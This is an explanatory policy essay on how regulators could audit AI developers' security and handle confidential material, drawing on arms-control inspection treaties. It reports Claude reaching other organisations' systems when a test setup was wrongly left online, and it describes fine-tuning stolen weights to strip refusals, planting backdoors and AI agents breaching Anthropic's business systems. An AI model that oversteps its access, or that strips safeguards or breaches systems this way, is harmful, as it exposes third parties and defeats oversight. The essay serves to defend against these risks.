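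Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and the Commission can request documents to check compliance. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. No treaty gives international auditors access to such records, although the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend would include information security audits.

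### What a theft does to an auditor's findings

The argument for auditing security is that a licence or limit works only while it binds everyone who has the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run them with the safeguards removed, so a regulator that ignores security can't rely on its other findings.

A licence doesn't bind someone who steals a model, but other rules might. Theft is a crime, and a limit on chips applies to whoever owns them. However, running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 500 gigabytes, so it fits on a single server with eight H100s, which have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. Eight H100s is half the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 16.

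How easily a thief can remove a model's safeguards depends on where they are. Filters that screen requests are separate programs on the company's servers, so stealing the weights doesn't capture them. The model's tendency to refuse some requests is in the weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite research that did so efficiently with one of Meta's Llama 2 models. Their paper, the report of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, also describes WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned a public model, GPT-J 6B, on data about malware. GPT-J had little safety training to remove, so this case shows only that people readily repurpose weights they can obtain.

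Missing knowledge is harder for a thief to overcome. If the developer filtered hazardous biology out of the training data, the thief has to find that material and train the model on it.

After a model is stolen, an auditor can no longer rely on any finding about who will use it and how. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, protects the public only as long as nobody copies the file. Theft doesn't invalidate findings about the past. If an auditor has established that a training run used 6×10²³ FLOP, a later theft doesn't make her wrong. But an intruder who can change files threatens those findings too, because they could alter the evidence before the auditor sees it.

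When a model's weights are public, anyone can download them, so the auditor doesn't need to check who has access. She should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and test the model without them. Security still matters before publication, when an intruder could plant a backdoor that users would then download with the model, and for any versions the developer doesn't release.

Public models also weaken the argument for keeping other models closed. If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good at finding software flaws, a thief gains little by stealing a slightly better one. The regulator should therefore demand the strictest security for models that are much more capable than any public one, and could relax it as public models catch up.

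### The recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder in one of its executive conference rooms, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarises the Justice Department's press release, adds that his defence has asked the public to withhold judgment.

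OpenAI confirms that it found the device, reported it to the FBI and fired the engineer, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company also says he planted it, which prosecutors still have to prove. The criminal complaint alleges that cameras recorded him near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which had none, and it allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint gives no reason why he might have wanted the recordings.

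OpenAI says it has "no indications" that the engineer improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The reliability of that statement depends on the access logs, so an auditor would check that they cover every place where OpenAI stores weights, and then read the engineer's entries since he joined in July 2025. She would also ask for the room's calendar. Bot Mutiny reports that the device was put in the room on about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. If nobody can play the recordings, the list of meetings in those two days is the best guide to what they might contain.

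Even a perfect log of file access would not have revealed this recorder. Hurel and colleagues call it "capability reconstruction" when an adversary learns enough about a developer's methods and data to build a similar model without the original file. Executives' conversations could help with that, though there is no public evidence that the ones in this case did. A security audit should therefore cover door badges, cameras and searches of meeting rooms. Records from ordinary office software are also useful. The complaint cites inquiries about buildings, meeting rooms and calendars that the engineer allegedly made through a productivity tool.

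### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's systems

Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, a security startup, in 2026. In October, Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems, under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. The agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales and personnel (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Neither company has named the suppliers.

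Cathedral says it breached Anthropic's internal systems within 12 hours. Anthropic confirms the entry but disputes much of what Cathedral says about it. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the *Washington Post*'s reading of Cathedral's draft.

| | Cathedral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The agents found a way in within 12 hours | Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software |
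| Material reached | Salaries, job offers, meeting records and Slack messages about advanced models | Limited parts of the sales, personnel and IT systems, with some business contacts and basic account records, but no weights, AI system code or customers' conversations with Claude |
| Conduct | It kept its access to data to a minimum | It broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it did |
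| Importance | A wake-up call for American companies | Cathedral overstates the implications for national security |

Both accounts of the time may be true if Cathedral started timing when the agents turned to the business software. Anthropic's access logs should show when each attempt began, and probably whether Cathedral left anything out of its report. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security tools to the government and businesses, and Anthropic has to convince customers that it can protect its models.

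One of Anthropic's statements needs a date before an auditor could use it. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that monitoring flagged "some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic shut off access "the same day". This could mean the day of the first alert or the day of the report. If it means the day of the report, and the alert came several days earlier, Anthropic responded much more slowly than the statement suggests. The auditor would also want to know which activity the monitoring missed.

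Alex Stamos, security chief of the coding company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, though connected outside software is a hard problem for every company.

Cathedral failed against Anthropic's own software and didn't reach the weights, which is reassuring. But the business systems may still have offered a route to them, because staff sometimes put passwords in messages. In a 2025 case that Hurel and colleagues describe, thieves stole the login tokens of a chatbot connected to many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the customer data for passwords and keys to other systems. An auditor should ask Anthropic whether the exposed messages contained any working logins for other systems, and whether it has changed them since.

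### Checking defences without collecting an attacker's guide

A penetration-test report describes the weaknesses that testers found in a company's defences and the steps they took to exploit them. A thief who gets the report can follow the same steps to exploit any weakness the company has not yet fixed. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the defences work, but without taking those instructions out of the building.

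An auditor can read the security test report on site and take away only a summary, for example that the testers found 14 flaws, three of them serious, and that one of the serious flaws is still unfixed. The company might show her an edited copy, so she should get the hash of the original from the testing firm.

An auditor can check the access log by drawing 300 random entries in which somebody opened a file of model weights and asking to see the approval for each. If none is missing, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all such entries lack one. This tests whether the company routinely approves access, but it could miss a theft, since a thief needs to copy the file only once. To look for theft, she has to sort the log by the amount of data sent out. A 182-gigabyte model file would take about 24 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, but a patient thief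 could send one gigabyte a day and finish in six months. The auditor should therefore add up each account's transfers over many months as well as look for large ones. She can also compare the dates when staff left with the dates when the company closed their accounts.

An auditor can also watch someone test a security control. She puts a dummy file, as large as the real weights, in the same store. At a time she chooses, an engineer without permission tries to copy it to an outside server. She notes whether the system blocks the copy, how long the alarm takes to go off and whether anyone acts on it. Afterwards she checks whether the access log recorded the attempt. The company could cheat by warning the staff on duty, so few people should know the date.

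For deeper testing, the regulator can rely on a specialist's signed statement of what they tested, when, how many serious flaws they found and how many remain. The regulator should choose both the specialist and the scope. The scope matters most, because a statement that covered only Anthropic's own software might have been honest and favourable while the business software was open to Cathedral. The dummy file is probably the best of these methods, because it tests both the alarm and the people who answer it, and reveals almost nothing about how to get in.

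### The regulator as a target

An international regulator would hold material from every developer it audits, so an attacker could gain more by breaking into it than into any one developer. Hurel and colleagues give the most detailed guidance on the security of outside evaluators, based on three workshops and consultations with a total of 39 experts. Google supported the project, and the risk ratings are the experts' judgement, not measurements. The study did not consider open models or regulators. Applying its findings to a regulator is therefore an inference, but a stolen login works the same way at a regulator as at an outside evaluator.

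The risk from a kind of access is rated high when that access is a primary means of attack, meaning the attack would be much harder without it.

| Access | Risks rated high |
|---|---|
| Sending queries | Bypassing the safeguards |
| Reading weights and activations | Theft of the model, accidental exposure |
| Changing weights or safety controls | Tampering, bypassing the safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the audit |
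| Training data | Reconstruction of the developer's methods, accidental exposure |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| The model's tools and outside connections | Access that outlasts the audit |
| Servers that run the model | Stolen logins, access that outlasts the audit |

The power to change a model carries the most risk, and the European Commission can already request a form of it. A regulator should make changes only to a copy that nobody will deploy. The rating for test results is also a reason for the regulator to protect its own files, which would list the weak points of every model it had examined.

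Hurel and colleagues find that stolen logins and access left open after the work has ended amplify every other risk. Their remedies are mostly standard. Evaluators would pass a security check before getting any access, log in with a hardware key, have access only to what the task requires and report breaches promptly. The developer would set their logins to expire automatically, and both sides would look for dormant accounts. Contracts would require evaluators to destroy data. The remedies also include secure enclaves, which let a test run without exposing the weights.

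Outsiders with access to a model have leaked it before. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers without restricting what they could do with the files. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta had no way to recall it.

The auditor's test setup can also be dangerous. Capacity's *how anthropic ai was able to hack three companies* quotes Anthropic's explanation of three incidents in which Claude got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the connection live. Before each test, an auditor should try to reach an outside server from the test machine and confirm that she can't.

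Staff vetting would be harder for an international body than for a private evaluator. A state will put little trust in an inspector vouched for by a rival government, and may suspect that she works for that government's intelligence service. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreements let a state object to individual inspectors, and an AI treaty could do the same. The treaty would need to limit objections, because otherwise a state could reject every inspector who understood its systems.

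A developer could similarly keep the regulator out by never accepting that the regulator's systems pass the required security check. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. A treaty could have an independent body test the regulator's defences every year and require developers to accept a pass.

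## Limits on what auditors may see and keep

A regulator with weak security gives developers a fair reason to hold material back. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believes nobody reached sensitive information in either. Developers can also cite trade secrets, personal data, legal privilege or state security. On any of these grounds, a developer might refuse to show a document, redact parts of it, or show all of it under conditions that stop the auditor from taking it away. A developer can also keep material from the public but not from the auditor, for example by showing her its training code while insisting that she leave it out of her public report.

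### Four grounds for withholding

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it, and it keeps that value when an auditor with a duty of secrecy reads it. Trade secrecy therefore justifies safer inspection methods and the redaction of whatever competitors might read, but it doesn't justify refusing an inspection. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) takes roughly this position. The company says it can't publish commercially sensitive details, such as information about its computing power and training, so it shows them to evaluators and lets the evaluators publish their conclusions. Giving secrecy more weight can obstruct verification, as it did with the Biological Weapons Convention. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary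 information. The treaty still has no formal process for inspections.

Personal data usually justifies redaction. Apart from users' conversations, most of it is about staff and includes appraisals, medical leave and private remarks in chats. The company can replace each name with a code, such as "Engineer 14", and use the same code in every document, so the auditor can follow one person through many messages without learning who they are. Sometimes the auditor needs the name, for instance to check whether the executive who must approve each release did so. She can then read it on site without writing it down.

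Legal privilege protects confidential communication between lawyers and clients about legal advice. Of the four grounds for withholding, only this one justifies keeping back a whole document without offering a substitute, because people may stop asking lawyers whether their plans are lawful if they expect an inspector to read the letters. Privilege doesn't extend to the underlying facts, so a test log doesn't become privileged when an engineer forwards it to a lawyer.

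A company could abuse legal privilege by running every incident investigation through its legal department. To prevent that, auditors should get a list of the withheld documents, with the date, sender, recipients and general subject of each. An independent lawyer outside the audit team should read any that are in dispute. A treaty would also have to specify which lawyers' advice is privileged. In the European Commission's competition cases, privilege doesn't cover advice from a company's own staff lawyers, while American law generally does protect it.

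State security is the easiest ground for limiting access to abuse, because a state that invokes it can also refuse to explain why. Security can justify keeping inspectors away from a particular room or file, as long as the state offers another way to answer their question. Two arms-control treaties already work this way.

### Managed access in two treaties

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of a violation. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out the procedure. The inspected state must take the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. If the two sides disagree about where that edge is, they can negotiate for another 72 hours, after which the inspected state's proposal stands. The state must let the inspectors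 in within 108 hours of their arrival, the sum of these two periods. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours.

The nuclear equivalent is the IAEA's model Additional Protocol, a 1997 text that was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. It lets the agency's inspectors visit places that ordinary nuclear inspections don't cover.

| | Chemical challenge inspection | Nuclear Additional Protocol |
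|---|---|---|
| Notice | At least 12 hours before the team arrives | 24 hours, or usually 2 hours on a site where an inspection is already under way |
| Latest time of access | 108 hours after arrival, or about 27 hours at most declared facilities | The end of the notice period, in working hours |
| What the state may protect | Sensitive papers, displays and equipment. It may cover computers or log them off | Information that would help others build weapons, commercial secrets, and whatever safety and physical security require |
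| What it must offer instead | "Every reasonable effort" to show that a hidden object is unrelated to the suspicion | Enough access for credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material |

At a chemical site, the state might meet its duty by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive procedure and may not keep irrelevant material.

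The nuclear protocol lets a state identify in advance the places where it may want managed access. This is useful because a state that has already listed its sensitive places can't easily invent a new one when inspectors arrive. When the United States prepared its own protocol for ratification, it went further and specified, in a separate arrangement, some of the measures it intended to use to protect sensitive information (*U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, 2002).

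### When the evidence can be copied in seconds

These time limits suit a chemical plant, where a state needs days to remove a reactor vessel and traces of the chemicals may remain on the floor. Digital evidence is easier to move. The notice and the delay before access can add up to 120 hours, in which a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer 54 terabytes, or nearly 300 copies of the 182-gigabyte model in earlier examples. Even the nuclear protocol's two hours would be enough to transfer almost five copies, and deleting the originals would take less time than that.

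The developer could lodge hashes of its logs, checkpoints and model files with the regulator throughout the year, so that auditors could tell if it deleted any of these files after receiving notice of an inspection. This would work better than shortening the notice period, which wouldn't solve the problem.

The exit rules for chemical weapons inspections would also work poorly for AI. Inspectors may log, photograph and, within limits, search vehicles leaving the site, but they may not search people or private cars, and a person can carry a model out on a memory stick. Searching everyone would be intrusive and would still miss a model sent over the network, so auditors would do better to measure outgoing data traffic.

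A managed access clause that lets a state log off its computers during an inspection is a minor concession at a chemical plant. In a data centre, however, the computers hold nearly all the evidence, so an AI treaty that copied the clause would let the state withhold that evidence. The treaty would have to specify what inspectors get instead, such as an agreed set of searches that the state's own staff run while inspectors watch.

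Random selection would also work well for AI audits. A chemical site can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to enter, and a data centre could let auditors choose 30 of its 300 storage servers. Under ordinary nuclear safeguards, a state can ask the agency to draw a boundary around a commercially sensitive step of a process and measure what goes in and comes out. Auditors could do the same with a secret training program by recording the chips, electricity and data that go in and the hash of the model that comes out.

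Copying by inspectors is also a danger. Unlike a chemical inspector, who can take away a sample, an AI inspector could take away the entire product, and nobody could later prove that she had deleted her copy. The rules therefore have to stop her from making one.

*Article XIII* of the If Anyone Builds It draft treaty has the agency's officials test models at the agency's own facilities or at monitored data centres. Other states get access to a model they didn't train only if its owner agrees. However, the agency's head could share detailed information with states or the public if they judge that this "may be necessary" to reduce the chance of human extinction. An exception for emergencies is reasonable, but "may be necessary" is a low bar, and the draft gives the owner no chance to object before the head shares the information.

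### Confidentiality rules in the European Union

Under Article 3 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission has to assess an outside expert's information security before the appointment, and the expert must maintain it throughout. Experts also have to declare their interests. The Commission can dismiss an expert who fails to protect secrets or whose independence is in serious doubt.

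The Commission must consider an expert's recent contracts with providers. METR and Apollo Research now work inside the leading companies, which gives them both the experience the Commission needs and the ties it must weigh. The regulation doesn't automatically exclude them, but a company under evaluation could object to them because of those ties.

Article 8 protects one company's secrets from another. Suppose the Commission accuses Company A of inadequate safety tests, and its file includes Company B's test transcripts for comparison. Company A needs to see the evidence to defend itself. After receiving the Commission's preliminary findings, it can ask for every document the findings mention, with Company B's secrets blacked out. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom Company A has named in advance can read the rest of the file without redactions, and they may not tell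 Company A what is in it. Any of them who takes a job with Company A or a competitor within three years after the investigation must inform the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside experts.

This is a sensible compromise, but it makes Company A's defence harder. The company's own engineers may be best able to explain why a comparison with Company B is unfair, but they never see the full transcripts. The outside experts have one week to ask for a version that Company A can read.

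Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe every redaction. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. If the Commission still decides to disclose the material, it must wait at least another week, which gives the company time to go to court. A treaty could copy this procedure almost unchanged to discourage companies from marking every page confidential.

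The rules on keeping material are less clear. The AI Act requires authorities to delete data when they no longer need it, and the regulation extends this duty to the outside experts. But the Commission has five years to impose a fine, and some of its investigative steps restart that period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if there is a court case. The Commission could argue that it needs a file for that whole time. For model weights, it would be safer for the Commission to keep the hash, delete its copy and require the company to preserve the original.

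### Ways of looking without taking

The best protection depends on the kind of secret. Model weights are easy to copy but impossible to memorise, so an auditor can safely examine them on a machine that blocks copying. This doesn't protect a new training method, which may fit into one sentence that she could remember.

**Clean rooms and supervised terminals.** A clean room is a locked room with a computer that has no outside connection. The auditor leaves her phone at the door, and a guard checks her notes when she leaves. A supervised terminal records or displays everything she does. Both are available now. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An independent party could keep the record of the auditor's searches hidden from the company and open it only if there is a leak.

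Neither method protects ideas, which auditors can remember after they leave. Regulators can bar inspectors from working for a developer for some time after an audit, but this is expensive. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A regulator that kept an inspector out of the industry for two years would probably have to pay her for that time.

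A secure enclave is protected hardware that can run a regulator's secret questions on a developer's secret model. The enclave first sends both sides an attestation of the program it is running. If this is the program they approved, each side sends the key to its encrypted files. The enclave decrypts the files internally, runs the test and releases only the score. A score between 0 and 1,000 carries about ten bits, so it would take roughly 146 billion tests to extract a 182-gigabyte model this way.

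The hardware is the weak point, because researchers with physical access to commercial enclaves have repeatedly extracted secrets from them, and a state that owns the data centre always has that access. A bare score can also hide mistakes, such as a program that crashed on half the questions. Both sides therefore need to inspect the test program beforehand, which fits Harack and colleagues' recommendation to make the infrastructure transparent and keep the test content secret.

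**Zero-knowledge proofs.** A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Many of these proofs build on commitments, which lock in a number without disclosing it. Suppose a treaty limits a company's training to 10 units of computing a year, and the company does two runs, of 3 and 4 units, but wants to hide how it divided them. It picks a secret random number for each run, here 5 and 3, and calculates

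2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944 and 2⁴ × 3³ = 432.

It divides each result by 23 and gives the regulator only the remainders, 12 and 18. At the end of the year, it reports that the runs add up to 7 and the random numbers to 8. The regulator multiplies 12 by 18 to get 216, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. It then calculates 2⁷ × 3⁸ = 839,808, which also leaves 9. The remainders match, so the reported total fits, and the regulator hasn't learned the size of either run.

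With numbers this small, the company could easily find a false total that also fits, so real systems use enormous numbers. A full zero-knowledge proof could hide the total as well and show only that it was under 10. But the proof would be just as convincing if the company entered 3 for a run that used 30 units. Either the figures have to come from a meter that the company doesn't control, or the proof has to cover the training computation itself, and generating such a proof is still too slow for large models.

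**A neutral data centre.** Two states that distrust each other's hardware could build a data centre together. Harack and colleagues describe a "mutually verified data center" that runs computations without exposing either side's secrets, alongside special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. No such site exists yet. The two states might buy 1,000 chips for it and let each other's engineers take 100 of them apart. If 30 of the chips had been tampered with, the engineers would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. With only one bad chip, the chance would fall to 10%, and that chip might be enough to leak a cryptographic key.

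### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026

Auditors already work inside two leading companies, on terms the companies chose to offer. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams (Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some details.

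| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices across the company | A set task for each. Apollo Research has six people for four months to study whether models undermine attempts to align or control them. Transluce has six weeks to review internal alignment tests |
| Veto on publication | None | None reported; the assessors publish independently |
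| Redaction | Preset categories, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can request one |
| Right to describe the limits | METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive promised. Sam Altman said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI ran the pilot voluntarily. Apollo Research had argued seven weeks earlier, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*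 (2026), that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. It then accepted less, perhaps reasonably, since the alternative may have been no access.

Anthropic has redacted a great deal in practice, although its terms look more generous. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the preset categories. The assessment may have run under a separate agreement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

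Readers of that assessment have to take METR's word for a good deal, but they know they are doing so. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

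Regulators should copy the way METR (2026) reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR read the full version, then assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. Rival governments would need more, because neither would accept a finding about the other from an inspector who couldn't show the evidence. A treaty could let a few cleared experts from each side read the full file at the regulator's offices, much as Article 8 does for outside lawyers.

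### Treating a refusal as evidence

To draw an adverse inference is to treat an unjustified refusal of access as evidence against the auditee. The argument for allowing this is that a developer with something to hide would otherwise always refuse. A national regulator can fine a company for refusing, but an international one may be unable to, so an adverse inference could be its only response.

The danger is that honest developers refuse too. Suppose a regulator asks 1,000 developers for a sensitive file, and 100 of them have broken a rule. If 80 of the rule-breakers and 90 of the 900 honest developers refuse, more than half of the 170 developers who refuse are honest.

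Suppose the regulator offers those 170 developers a safer way of showing the file, such as a clean room, and 81 of the 90 honest developers accept but only 16 of the 80 rule-breakers do. That leaves 73 developers that have refused twice, of which 64, or 88%, have broken the rule. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a regulator should offer managed access before drawing an inference from a refusal.

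Even repeated refusals do not prove that a government is hiding what inspectors suspect. Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors in the 1990s helped convince other governments that it was hiding chemical and biological weapons, but American investigators found no stockpiles after the 2003 invasion. A government may obstruct inspectors out of pride, fear of spies or a wish to keep its neighbours unsure of what weapons it has.

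Both arms-control treaties contain rules that would limit the damage. The nuclear protocol bars the agency from drawing a conclusion about an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to explain it. Chemical inspectors must report how much access and cooperation they got and how far this let them do their job, which gives governments the facts about a refusal without declaring anyone guilty.

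A fair rule for AI would let the regulator draw an inference when a company withholds a file, but would require it to give its reasons in writing, offer at least one safer method of inspection, and infer only the fact that the file would have settled. If a company refuses to show the log of one training run, the regulator could assume that the run exceeded the limit, but not that the company stole its training data. Nobody should draw an inference from a valid claim of legal privilege, because that would punish people for taking legal advice.

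### A military model in a state-run data centre

Suppose a defence ministry uses its own data centre, which has 20,000 chips, to train a model that plans air strikes. A treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speeds in earlier examples, the site could reach that limit in 35 hours. The training data, the model and the questions officers ask it are military secrets, and the ministry won't let foreign inspectors see them.

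An adverse inference from a defence ministry's refusal would be nearly useless. If 95% of honest ministries would refuse, along with every dishonest one, a refusal raises the probability that a ministry is dishonest from 10% to only about 10.5%. Nuclear inspections offer little precedent, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states choose which measures of the Additional Protocol to accept. Even a well-founded suspicion may not lead to an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states don't invoke challenge inspections against a violator backed by a great power, and propose that unusual computing activity should trigger them automatically.

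A better precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. They could check for banned missiles without learning everything that went on inside.

Inspectors at the ministry's data centre could likewise inspect the hardware without reading any military files. They could count the chips, seal a meter onto the power supply, and check that only slow cables link each group of 128 chips to the others. One group would need about 226 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so this limit would slow a forbidden training run but not prevent it. The inspectors would have to enter the building to check the cables, which the ministry might allow if it could cover everything else.

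This approach fails for rules about what the model does. A power meter could not check, for example, a treaty rule that a model may not select targets without a human decision. Harack and colleagues' five-year estimate for rules on data-centre computing already assumes that armed forces will use AI for secret work. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even after those five years.

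The most recent joint work on the problem, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), discusses how to turn general aims into concrete claims that the other side can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. At a military site, oversight by visiting inspectors would probably meet the most resistance. A cryptographic proof would reveal less, but somebody would have to trust the figures that go into it. Infrastructure such as meters and restricted cables looks the most acceptable, if both sides trust the equipment.

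Shih and colleagues acknowledge that these mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Official talks are at an earlier stage. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that in September the two countries agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system, which would not need inspectors, for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. A sealed power meter would be a sensible first project, because engineers from both countries could take samples apart before either government installed one in a military building.
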